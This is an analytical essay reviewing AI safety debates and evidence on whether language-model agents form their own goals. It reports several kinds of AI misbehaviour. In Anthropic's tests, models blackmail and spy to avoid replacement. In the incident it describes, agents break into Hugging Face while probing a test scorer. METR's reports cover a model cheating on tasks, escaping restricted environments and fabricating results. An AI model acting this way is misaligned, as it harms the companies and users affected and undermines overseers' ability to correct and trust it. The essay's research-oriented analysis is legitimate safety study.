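Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, thought that goals would come with competence. He made the argument under his forum name. So8res (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This makes no claim about feelings. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares's argument runs roughly as follows:

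1. A long task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifted to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish.
3. A system that does finish must therefore keep returning to the same target.
4. To do this is to want the target in the behaviourist sense.

He added, with less argument, that the target need not be what the developers trained for or what the user asked for. He cited birth control as evidence that people never pursued descendants for their own sake, only other things that used to produce them. If an AI similarly acquired a mix of aims that only correlated with success in training, it might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

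The first part of the argument is nearly true by definition, as Soares acknowledged, and later systems fit it. A coding agent that works for eight hours has to keep returning to its task after failed tests. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some related evidence. It introduced simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. General ability could explain much of that, since a better model will probably do better on both, and none of these tests shows where the target comes from.

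Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thought the argument went wrong here. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he pointed out that if an AI pursues whatever the prompt names, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about danger concern an AI whose wants people can't control or test. He accused Soares of relying on two meanings of "want". He suggested asking the same system how to maximise Y instead of X and seeing whether it still pursues the same thing.

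Soares gave part of an answer in an earlier comment, which another participant quoted. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game, because the list would have to cover every reply its opponent might make. The program has to keep running throughout the game, and so does any system that handles a world it can't fully predict. Greenblatt replied that one can query the system afresh at each step. He imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how well it seems to serve the project. The AI might learn to produce work that the rater approves of without caring how the project ends. That could make it less effective, but Greenblatt thought how much less was an open question.

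Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who largely agreed with Soares, answered that a want is still a want even if people can see and control it. He placed prompted models in scaffolds partway along a spectrum of wanting, and treated control as a separate question. His answer settles most of the dispute about the word "want", but leaves open whether the target stays under the user's control. Greenblatt conceded that scaffolded agents would lose their safety if most of their power came from "a bunch of RL" (reinforcement learning), and developers have since done a lot of it.

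A later review on the page of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, apparently by the researcher Steven Byrnes, objected that even uncontrolled wanting need not end in disaster. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, as people do, and choose integrity when the two conflict. It could also want things in a way that never makes betrayal look attractive, or people could decline to build such systems. Soares had discussed none of these possibilities. They all require developers to influence what a model ends up wanting, so it matters what training has produced.

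Experiments can look for three kinds of goal: one that someone assigns to the model, an unassigned sub-goal that the model adopts because it helps with the assigned one, and a lasting goal that stays the same when the prompt asks for something else. Only a lasting goal would refute the claim that the network has no goals of its own.

### Pursuing an assigned goal

When an agent fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

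GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0])

E[R_π] is the agent's average result, E[R_0] is the result of acting at random, and E[R_c] is the result the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the agent does no better than chance.

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two blocks picked at random average 15 centimetres together. An agent that could measure perfectly would average 17.5. If an agent's towers average only 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6. For an agent that measures badly, the 17.5 is replaced by the lower average that its measuring allows, so it can still score 1 by reaching that average.

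The measurements had random errors of about 10%, and the prompt allowed the agent to repeat measurements. Everitt and colleagues tested each model on measuring alone, then used the result to calculate how well it should do on the whole task. In another task, the agent had to work out how to make two towers of nearly equal height from blocks of known heights. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted Wikipedia passages as a distraction. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

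Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. None clearly reached full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

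The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and mostly also in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least in tasks with blocks. Goal-directedness also differs from skill, since GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the other models when it also had to choose one.

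The low scores are hard to interpret, though. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may be pursuing its assigned goal weakly, or it may also be giving weight to brevity. The tests measured only the goal in the prompt, so the results fit either explanation. The tests also excluded reasoning models, which kept inventing the program's replies.

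*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent follows its goal or only responds to how the task looks. The agent coped with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. It did worse on harder tasks, as expected, but also when it met cues that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task. The study also examined the network's internal activity for information about the goal, before and after the agent reasoned.

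Together with the long tasks that agents now finish, this is strong evidence that models pursue the goals they are assigned, though imperfectly. It is compatible with everything Christiano said, because a different prompt would have produced a different tower.

### Sub-goals that nobody assigned

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is otherwise sceptical about claims of AI scheming, but it accepts that agents already form goals that people didn't instruct them to. In its example, an agent that has to solve a coding problem may decide to download a software library and then do so, though nobody mentioned a library. Any multi-step plan contains goals like this, and they become alarming only when a step that would help is one the user would forbid.

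For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 leading models from several developers to work in invented companies. The models had harmless business goals, access to sensitive information and permission to send emails unsupervised. Anthropic varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal and whether the company planned to replace the model. According to highlights published by beSpacific, models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal. The harmful acts included blackmail and corporate espionage.

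Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a chart of the four combinations of goal conflict and threat of replacement. Only the combination with neither has a tick, and the other three have warning signs. The comparison shows that the models weren't harmful at random. Where the company's direction conflicted with the model's goal, the model may just have been pursuing its assigned goal by terrible means. Where there was a threat but no conflict, something else must explain the behaviour if the replacement would pursue the same goal, because staying in place would do nothing for that goal.

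The behaviour could come from a lasting aim of self-preservation. It could also come from the story, as Shanahan and his co-authors suggested about Bing Chat, because an email announcing that the AI will be replaced sets up a familiar plot. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not to confusion, in an explanation that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, but a character in a story can reason strategically too. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use.

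Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for its wild relatives. In the best-known sentence from the project, Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. When Terrace recorded and counted Nim's signs, he discovered that the trainers had been prompting them without realising it.

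They saw similar faults in research on scheming. It relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in the language of human motives. They concluded that the evidence didn't support strong claims in either direction. Some set-ups also steered models towards the behaviour being tested. One study told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and that "nothing else matters", then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. A model that disobeyed the developers by disabling their oversight in that test was following its prompt.

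Only some of these criticisms apply to Anthropic's tests. The condition with neither conflict nor threat is a control of the kind Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and results from 16 models are more than an anecdote. But the set-ups were still leading, because they left a harmful act as the only way out. A further control would keep the threat and the plot but make blackmail useless, for example by having the company replace the model whatever happens. A model pursuing its own survival should then stop blackmailing, while one continuing a familiar story might still do it.

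The comparison with Nim also proves less about goals than about language. Terrace showed that the chimpanzee wasn't forming sentences, but nobody doubted that it wanted the orange. Likewise, a model that cheated or threatened somebody may still have been pursuing an outcome, even if there is a simple explanation of how it came to do so.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had written a scenario about replacement for them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they were looking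 for a way to pass anyway. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some even risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, so trying to raise their own scores doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

The investigators drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which answers the complaint about anecdotes fairly well, though they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The objection that a hacking test invites the model to play a hacker explains why the agents in the test would hack, but not why they took an interest in the scorer. Nobody had assigned them the sub-goal of understanding the scorer, and they pursued it to a real company's detriment.

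Together with the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol in June, this is strong evidence that models form sub-goals they weren't assigned, including harmful ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a report of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from restricted environments or fabricating results. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning caused such behaviour. The tax test example shows a plausible way it could, but doesn't establish that it did in these models.

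### Goals that last from one prompt to the next

A lasting goal should show up as a consistent set of preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

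They then tried to fit a utility to every outcome, meaning a number that says how much the model values it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than that of the other outcome and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

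Numerical utilities can't fit a model's choices well if the choices are circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, and the researchers could partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

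Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

These are mostly stated preferences, and someone can state consistent preferences without ever acting on them. The researchers therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save if a particular museum caught fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, well above chance for a question with many possible answers, so the rankings carry over from one kind of question to another. But the models only had to name a painting, not take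 any action or overcome any obstacle to save it.

Averaging over both orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" reverses its choice whenever the researchers swap the options, but the average makes it look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright. They treat the ranking inferred from the model's choices as its real values. One could equally conclude that the model's answer depends on how the question is asked.

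Another part of the study counts against the claim that such values belong to the network. To compare the models with politicians, the study used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The same weights can therefore produce many different rankings. The ranking that appears without such a prompt seems to belong to the assistant character that training made the default. This character's preferences matter in practice because it is present in nearly every conversation. But they are evidence of a lasting goal only to the extent that they persist when the model plays a different role.

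Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suspected that this came from overlap in the models' training text. If they are right, much of the consistency comes from learning to predict text rather than from rewards. A model that predicted one coherent author well would also give coherent answers. The study is good evidence that large models have orderly preferences in their default role, but only weak evidence that they pursue them.

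The most plausible candidate for a lasting goal is a passing score, which is less exotic than self-preservation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get passing scores by forbidden means in METR's software tasks, and it was also among the models that OpenAI was testing in July. Christiano thought in 2023 that a system which earns high rewards in many settings would be especially likely to want reward or something that regularly goes with it, and a passing score would fit that description. But both settings were tests, so a pass was also more or less what the model had been asked for. There is fairly good evidence that it seeks a pass across tests, but still little evidence that it would do so when the prompt asks for something else.

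## How people in AI safety argued over the evidence

People in AI safety decided what agents meant without waiting for experiments on lasting goals. Several published conclusions about AutoGPT when it was a few weeks old and had accomplished almost nothing. Some thought the danger was now closer, some thought it was smaller, and at least one thought it was both.

### Better a weak agent now

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in April 2023 that it was good that agents had arrived so early and worked so badly. He accepted that GPT-4 by itself was not an agent and had no goals, and he would have preferred to keep it that way. But that would have required everyone to refrain from putting a model in a loop, which people plainly wouldn't do.

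He reasoned that if people were going to turn every model into an agent, they had better start with a weak one. Otherwise companies might improve their models for years while nobody ran them as agents, until somebody added a loop to a very capable one. He called this build-up of unused ability an "agent overhang". Weak agents would put the ability to use gradually, and their small accidents would warn people and give them time to correct mistakes.

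A commenter thought this was bad reasoning, because the main evidence that people wouldn't refrain from building agents was AutoGPT itself. The commenter argued that the people worried about AI had barely pushed back, and that hardly anyone was calling for a ban. It's true that nobody had seriously tried to stop agents from being built. But such a plan was unlikely to last if one game developer could defeat it by writing a short program.

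The argument also depends on models having a lot of ability that they can use only with a scaffold. But much of the improvement in agents since 2023 came from the models themselves, so this overhang of unused ability was probably smaller than Mowshowitz feared. He was right that agents would improve through many intermediate stages, but AutoGPT may have had little to do with that.

### Whether to publish what agents can do

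ARC Evals was testing agents built from GPT-4 and Claude, and the overhang meant that companies might use its findings, if published, to build better agents. Paul Christiano argued for publishing them anyway in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023).

He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, because someone would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day would be worth at least twice as much once AI was powerful, since researchers could then study real failures and governments would be paying attention. If b is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect of the speed-up is

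b × v − 1

With his guesses of 0.5 and 2, the result is exactly zero. He did say he would feel ambivalent about speeding up agents even if they had no bearing on safety. The result is +0.8 if b is 0.9 and −0.6 if b is 0.2, so the sign depends on a number nobody had measured. One commenter argued that b may be small because work on agents now also teaches people how to get more out of stronger models later.

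Christiano's argument for publishing depended more on how people would use the information. Developers who underestimate a model may take too few precautions, for example by assuming that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the downsides.

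One reader worried that companies would compete for the best score. ARC Evals had published only how many of its agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare models. By 2025, under the name METR, it was publishing a time horizon for each model by name. This moved it closer to Christiano's position, but doesn't show that his ratio was right.

### Goals written in English

Seth Herd argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023) that agents made it more urgent to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His reason was that a scaffold supplied things that human thinking relies on, such as memory for events and checks on one's own progress. He had expected something like this, but not that BabyAGI would take only about three days to build. ChaosGPT gave him his first "visceral fear" of an AI destroying humanity. Since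 anyone could start such an agent, he thought the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, including the breaking of all encryption.

He also thought parts of the problem had become easier, because these agents took their goals in English and reasoned in English. A developer could read the plan, and could add "don't harm anyone" to an instruction to make money. Herd listed ways this could still fail. The agent might misread the goal, lose track of it while pursuing sub-goals, or drift away from it if the system kept learning. Someone made the same case in another discussion, and a critic answered that anybody could retrain a model to remove its ethical constraints.

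Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, went further in 2023 and argued that "language agents" greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. These are systems like the characters in Park's simulated town, whose beliefs, desires and plans are sentences in a file. They compared these agents with systems trained on rewards. Researchers once wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after it had more than enough. The two philosophers argued that a language agent told to stack the bricks or open the chests should make neither mistake, because it can use its language model to interpret the instruction correctly.

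To estimate the effect on risk, they started from four probabilities that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had proposed in 2021, each conditional on the ones before it and on somebody building AGI. They then reduced the first three in two ways, one drastic and one modest:

| Claim | Carlsmith | Drastic reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
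| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

These figures include a judgement that developers will actually build AGI this way. If q is the probability that they do, and r is the risk when they do, the total is

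q × r + (1 − q) × 10%

Even if language agents carried no risk, q would have to be at least 81% to reduce the total risk to 1.9%, and at least 99.5% to reduce it to 0.05%. The argument therefore requires great confidence about what companies will build, as well as about the safety of language agents.

The main objection in the comments was to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that the model inside the agent has no reason to steer it toward aims of its own, because the model doesn't know its outputs are driving an agent. The commenter answered that training on human ratings already scores a model on fairly long tasks, so the model in effect learns that it is part of an agent. It might then learn goals that are stored in its weights and not in the file.

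The two philosophers replied that such a model would have to infer from isolated prompts that it was running an agent, form a plan to manipulate the agent, and store the plan where it could find it later but nobody else would notice. The commenter thought the model could learn from its prompt or training that it was running an agent, and could store the plan in the external memory. The philosophers answered that a model trained to act as an agent isn't what they meant by a language agent, and that their argument didn't require other designs to be safe. But as the commenter pointed out, the safety of other designs does matter to their estimate, which depends on which design becomes dominant.

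The commenter was right about the direction of development, since companies later trained their models on long tasks. The claim that the model lacks information about its situation was doubtful even in 2023, because AutoGPT, one of the post's examples, gave its model a list of tools and the user's goals.

People hoped they could read an agent's plans, and the results have been mixed. Investigators learned a good deal about the agents' reasons from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but only after the attack had happened.

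### A password and five dollars

Many of these disputes depended on whether people meant the network or the whole system, and people on every side switched between the two. Zack M. Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) is a dialogue between Simplicia, who finds language models encouraging, and Doomimir, who doesn't. Doomimir compares a model to a captured alien forced to act in a play. The alien can learn its lines perfectly, but that doesn't show what it would do if it were more intelligent.

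A reader of *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* objected that the argument assumes a hidden agent inside GPT-4, with goals of its own. The reader argued that language models had become far more capable without becoming more like such an agent.

Another reader answered with a puzzle about a text that gives the hash of a made-up password and breaks off just before the password itself. A person trying to complete the text could search for a string with that hash, or pay the author five dollars to reveal the password. The reader concluded that a little agency is part of ordinary human intelligence, and that a GPT that never finds such methods won't reach human level.

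The first reader pointed out that a GPT has to produce the next token immediately, so it cannot run a search or pay anybody. The second replied that this was exactly the limitation, and that a system like AutoGPT might one day overcome it. That may be true of the system, but it is not evidence of a hidden agent in the network, which is what they had been arguing about.

Simplicia, by contrast, cites the success of agents built from language models, with their readable chains of reasoning, to support her view that the model reasons by following human patterns. But a system's visible steps can look human even if the computation behind each step does not.

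### Who had seen it coming

Mowshowitz observed in April 2023 that some people were already calling AutoGPT inevitable and saying they had known all along. Some had evidence. Gwern's essay and the 2022 story about paperclips had both described how people would turn a tool into an agent. Christiano cited posts he had written in 2015 and 2016, which proposed that models could solve harder problems by writing out their reasoning and dividing up tasks. He admitted mentioning them mostly out of pride. Anyone can read the old posts and judge how close they came, but authors naturally pick the ones that came closest.

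Other claims are harder to check. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* wrote that "some of us" had known such agents were probably coming soon, but that the agents had blindsided many people concerned about alignment. The comment cites no earlier forecast, but it suggests that there might not be one because some safety researchers avoid publishing ideas that could speed up AI. That may be prudent, but it leaves no published record to show whether someone foresaw a development or only remembers foreseeing it.

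Sceptics about AI do this too. Kapoor reportedly said that METR's November 2026 results didn't surprise him. That may well be true, but a reader can't check it without a forecast he made before the results.

In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes of ARC Evals explained that her group writes a small amount of code to turn a language model into something more like an agent, then tests whether it can copy itself and acquire resources. Someone who thought a text predictor could never be part of an agent would have no reason to design this test.

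### What counts as a real agent

Constantin doubted that language models understood causes or could hold a goal steady, and she did not regard AutoGPT as the kind of agent that could threaten humanity. Mowshowitz discussed her view under the heading "No True Agent", a play on the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalization by declaring that the exceptions don't count. The heading is a little unfair to her, because she had said which abilities were missing, so a later system could prove her wrong by having them. Mowshowitz thought that if the abilities were missing, people would work hard to add them, because a real agent would be so profitable. Companies have since tried to add them, which supports his point about the incentive.

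In the same discussion, a defender of AutoGPT's agency changed definitions within a single exchange. The commenter first called something an agent if knowing its goal helps us predict it, and accepted that a calculator therefore has a small amount of agency. Later the commenter proposed a definition meant to exclude calculators, under which an agent can behave as if it were pursuing any goal someone gives it. AutoGPT easily meets this definition, but a fox probably doesn't, because people can't get it to pursue arbitrary goals.

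People who expected catastrophe also narrowed what they counted as a language model. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, held that language models could grow a thousandfold without becoming agents or ending the world. When someone suggested that a general AI could be made from language models and a clever scaffold, the reply was that this would no longer be "just an LLM". The other participant objected that the scaffold would be ordinary readable code, so the only opaque parts would still be language models.

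Ruthenis had warned in the original post that people might keep calling a system "just an LLM" after a small change had made it dangerous, so the definition was not an excuse made up later. But the definition makes the claim about safety very hard to refute, because a scaffolded model that did something terrible would already be outside the class the claim covers.

### Asking for a test in advance

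One way to deal with shifting definitions is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. Amjad Masad, who runs a programming company, had said that the ultimate test for an agent was to make money. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone who wasn't worried about agents would agree to start worrying if an agent passed that test, and if not, what would worry them.

Another reader proposed that the people who were worried test GPT-4 by asking it whether an AI has satisfied a request to end cancer if it kills all life on Earth. If GPT-4 answers yes, an agent that uses it to check plans might approve a catastrophe. The reader tried the test four times on an older model, GPT-3, and counted two of the answers as technically "yes", but disclosed that they hadn't decided beforehand when to stop.

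Someone else then put the question to GPT-4 four times. GPT-4 generally said that the AI had technically succeeded, or might have, but condemned what it had done. Because it was unclear whether this meant yes or no, the same person asked GPT-4 to reduce each answer to one word, and it gave four noes. The reader who had proposed the test had feared a worse result, and accepted this one as very tentative good news. As in the wider dispute, the result depended on a scoring rule that nobody had fixed in advance.

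Oliver Habryka, challenging the optimists, told Christiano that he knew of no reasonable task on which dividing the work among several calls to a model, as AutoGPT does, worked better than one good prompt. A commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its developers had removed parts of the scaffold one by one and found that they mattered. Habryka thanked the commenter for a good example but still suspected that a company like OpenAI would get further by training the model directly.

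Habryka's larger disagreement with Christiano was over whether AI would keep working through readable steps learned from people, as Christiano expected. Christiano offered to bet that the gap between a model's snap answers and its answers after written reasoning would widen, and that the further gain from tools would also grow. He guessed that training on whole tasks would make only a marginal difference. Habryka expected that training to make a much bigger difference, and expected the written reasoning to become a less faithful record of what the model was doing.

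Both were partly right, because companies used rewards to train models to write longer chains of reasoning. The dispute about faithfulness continued under the same post. One commenter thought Habryka's prediction had been largely falsified, since models still couldn't reliably combine even two facts without writing out the steps. The reply was that models answer most questions correctly with no visible reasoning, and that strange things were already appearing in the reasoning of DeepSeek's model.

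### Do present models tell us about later ones?

The deepest disagreement was over whether any of this evidence mattered. Ruthenis argued that it mattered very little:

1. The classic warnings concern systems that can plan in secret and steer the world toward their goals. People are the only clear example so far.
2. Studies of language models suggest that they don't do this.
3. Language models therefore fall outside the class that the warnings describe.
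4. Their good behaviour is no evidence about systems inside that class.
5. The property that makes language models safe also keeps them from doing original science, so companies will try to remove it.

The fear was that a researcher would correctly conclude that current models are safe, then later fix a limitation in the design without noticing that this limitation had kept the models safe.

How strongly good behaviour counts as evidence depends on how likely each theory made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that later AIs will scheme against people and that they won't. If the scheming theory gave a 95% chance that the models of 2023 would show no scheming, and the other theory gave 100%, then seeing none lowers the probability of the scheming theory from 50% to 49%. If the scheming theory gave a 50% chance instead, seeing none lowers its probability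 to 33%.

Ruthenis's critics thought some theories had made riskier predictions. One said it could have turned out that an AI as useful as GPT-4 had to be as wilful as a chimpanzee, which does what people want mainly for treats. Another pointed to constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers using a list of principles. This critic thought the pessimists' theory implied that the method would work badly, but it worked fairly well.

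Another critic questioned whether the limit on danger and the limit on usefulness are the same. AIs no smarter than people could transform research if they were cheap and a hundred times faster. They might also do all their serious planning in readable text, because the network could not do it within a single calculation. The critic gave only about a 15% chance that AI would automate research under that condition, but if it did, AI would be very useful without planning in secret. Ruthenis answered that turning language models into general agents by having them write out their thoughts would probably take too much computing power, so a new design would come first.

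A third critic argued that generalising from people could equally yield a reassuring conclusion, since people also tend to care about one another and have not destroyed the world. This critic still put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5% to 15%, but expected the danger to come from scaffolds and from people telling models to act badly. Ruthenis replied that when extinction is possible, the people building the systems should have to prove them safe. The critic thought that standard was far too strict, and by then they were arguing less about the evidence than about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

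Davis's dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* opens with the same problem. The character Simplicia shows GPT-4 agreeing that a user may shut it down to adjust its goals, and takes this as a sign that it would let people correct it. One reader objected that the user never tries to shut anything down. A real attempt would be something like pressing a button to clear the chat, the reader argued, and the model's polite reply is no evidence of how it would respond to that.

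In *The Standard Analogy*, Davis's sequel, Simplicia notes that Doomimir gives no weight to how easily people can get current AI to do what they want, and asks for the empirical evidence he has promised for his own view. Her request is fair, and it applies to both sides. Anyone who took GPT-4's politeness in 2023 as good news should take GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in 2026 as bad news, while those who dismissed the politeness as irrelevant need a reason to treat the cheating as confirmation. The reason might be that training on rewards has changed the kind of system, but anyone who argues this has to say when the change happened.

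### Predictions that had dates

Some of the claims from 2023 were specific enough to score as right or wrong. Mowshowitz made more than twenty, and warned that he would probably change his mind about many of them within weeks. The table includes a few of his claims for which later events provide evidence.

| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Herd, April 2023: an internet full of bots "thinking" and acting within a year | Agents were still unreliable in spring 2024, and Herd later called progress slower than he had expected | Wrong on the date |
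| Mowshowitz, April 2023: AutoGPT and its like will stay severely limited in the short term | The agents that ARC Evals tested that summer completed only the easiest tasks | Right |
| Mowshowitz: agents will matter economically once they have a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that takes long | GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and Willison judged coding agents very good that October | Right about the model, too early on the date |
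| Mowshowitz: by the end of 2023, agents will be loose on the internet with no way to shut them down | No well-documented case | Apparently wrong |
| Mowshowitz: a popular game full of model-driven characters within the year, and many more in 2024 | No well-known success on that schedule | Apparently wrong |
| Mowshowitz: agents built on GPT-5 will be much more robust | The 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to over 2 hours for GPT-5 | Right |
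| Christiano, July 2023: agents could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers didn't intend) | METR found extensive cheating in June 2026, while Epoch AI still found no model that met its standard for staff | Looks wrong |
| Christiano: training on whole tasks will make at most a marginal difference | Reasoning models trained on rewards solved problems that earlier models almost always failed | Probably wrong |
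| Habryka, 2023: much more training on whole tasks | Companies did this | Right |
| Constantin, April 2023: no agent that threatens humanity's existence in the 2020s | The decade has three years left | Undecided |

Ten predictions are too few to rank the people who made them, and some were much safer than others. Predicting that a bad program would stay bad for a while took little insight. The failed forecasts about games and uncontrollable agents named a specific event and a deadline, so they could be wrong in more ways.

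The entry for Christiano's first prediction needs a qualification, because he was describing agents whose every step a person would approve of, and the models that cheated had also learned from rewards for results. His explanation of why the readable design was safe may still be correct. He was wrong to expect that AI would mostly develop that way, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate was also weakest on how AI would develop.

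### Who took something back

Herd's later comment, written after the first reasoning models had appeared, is the fullest retrospective on the arguments of spring 2023. On the question in his title, whether agents had changed the alignment landscape, he wrote, "I'm not sure." He gave three reasons for agents' slow progress. Written reasoning had worked less well than he expected until companies trained models specifically for it. Agents had trouble reading web pages until they could process images of them. Developers had been more interested in improving models than in building agents. He still expected agents built on language models to be the first dangerous general AIs. But he had become more hopeful about controlling them, because companies train the models to follow instructions as people intend them.

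The discussions also include smaller corrections. Mowshowitz had confused the makers of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and corrected this after readers pointed it out. Ruthenis conceded that the phrase "Nearly No Data" might have come from wanting a provocative title, and restated the claim more modestly, saying that the workings of current models do not necessarily include everything that matters in a general AI.

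Such admissions are rare, but public posts are a selective record, because people with strong views write more of them and someone who changed their mind in 2024 had no particular reason to announce it. AutoGPT's users were also selective about what they posted. Mowshowitz noticed that few of them boasted about results, and took this as a sign that they had little to boast about.

The clearest recent retraction came in March 2026, when Cotra withdrew her January forecast of time horizons as too low. She could do this so quickly because she had specified a measure, a value and a date, which almost nobody arguing about AutoGPT had done.
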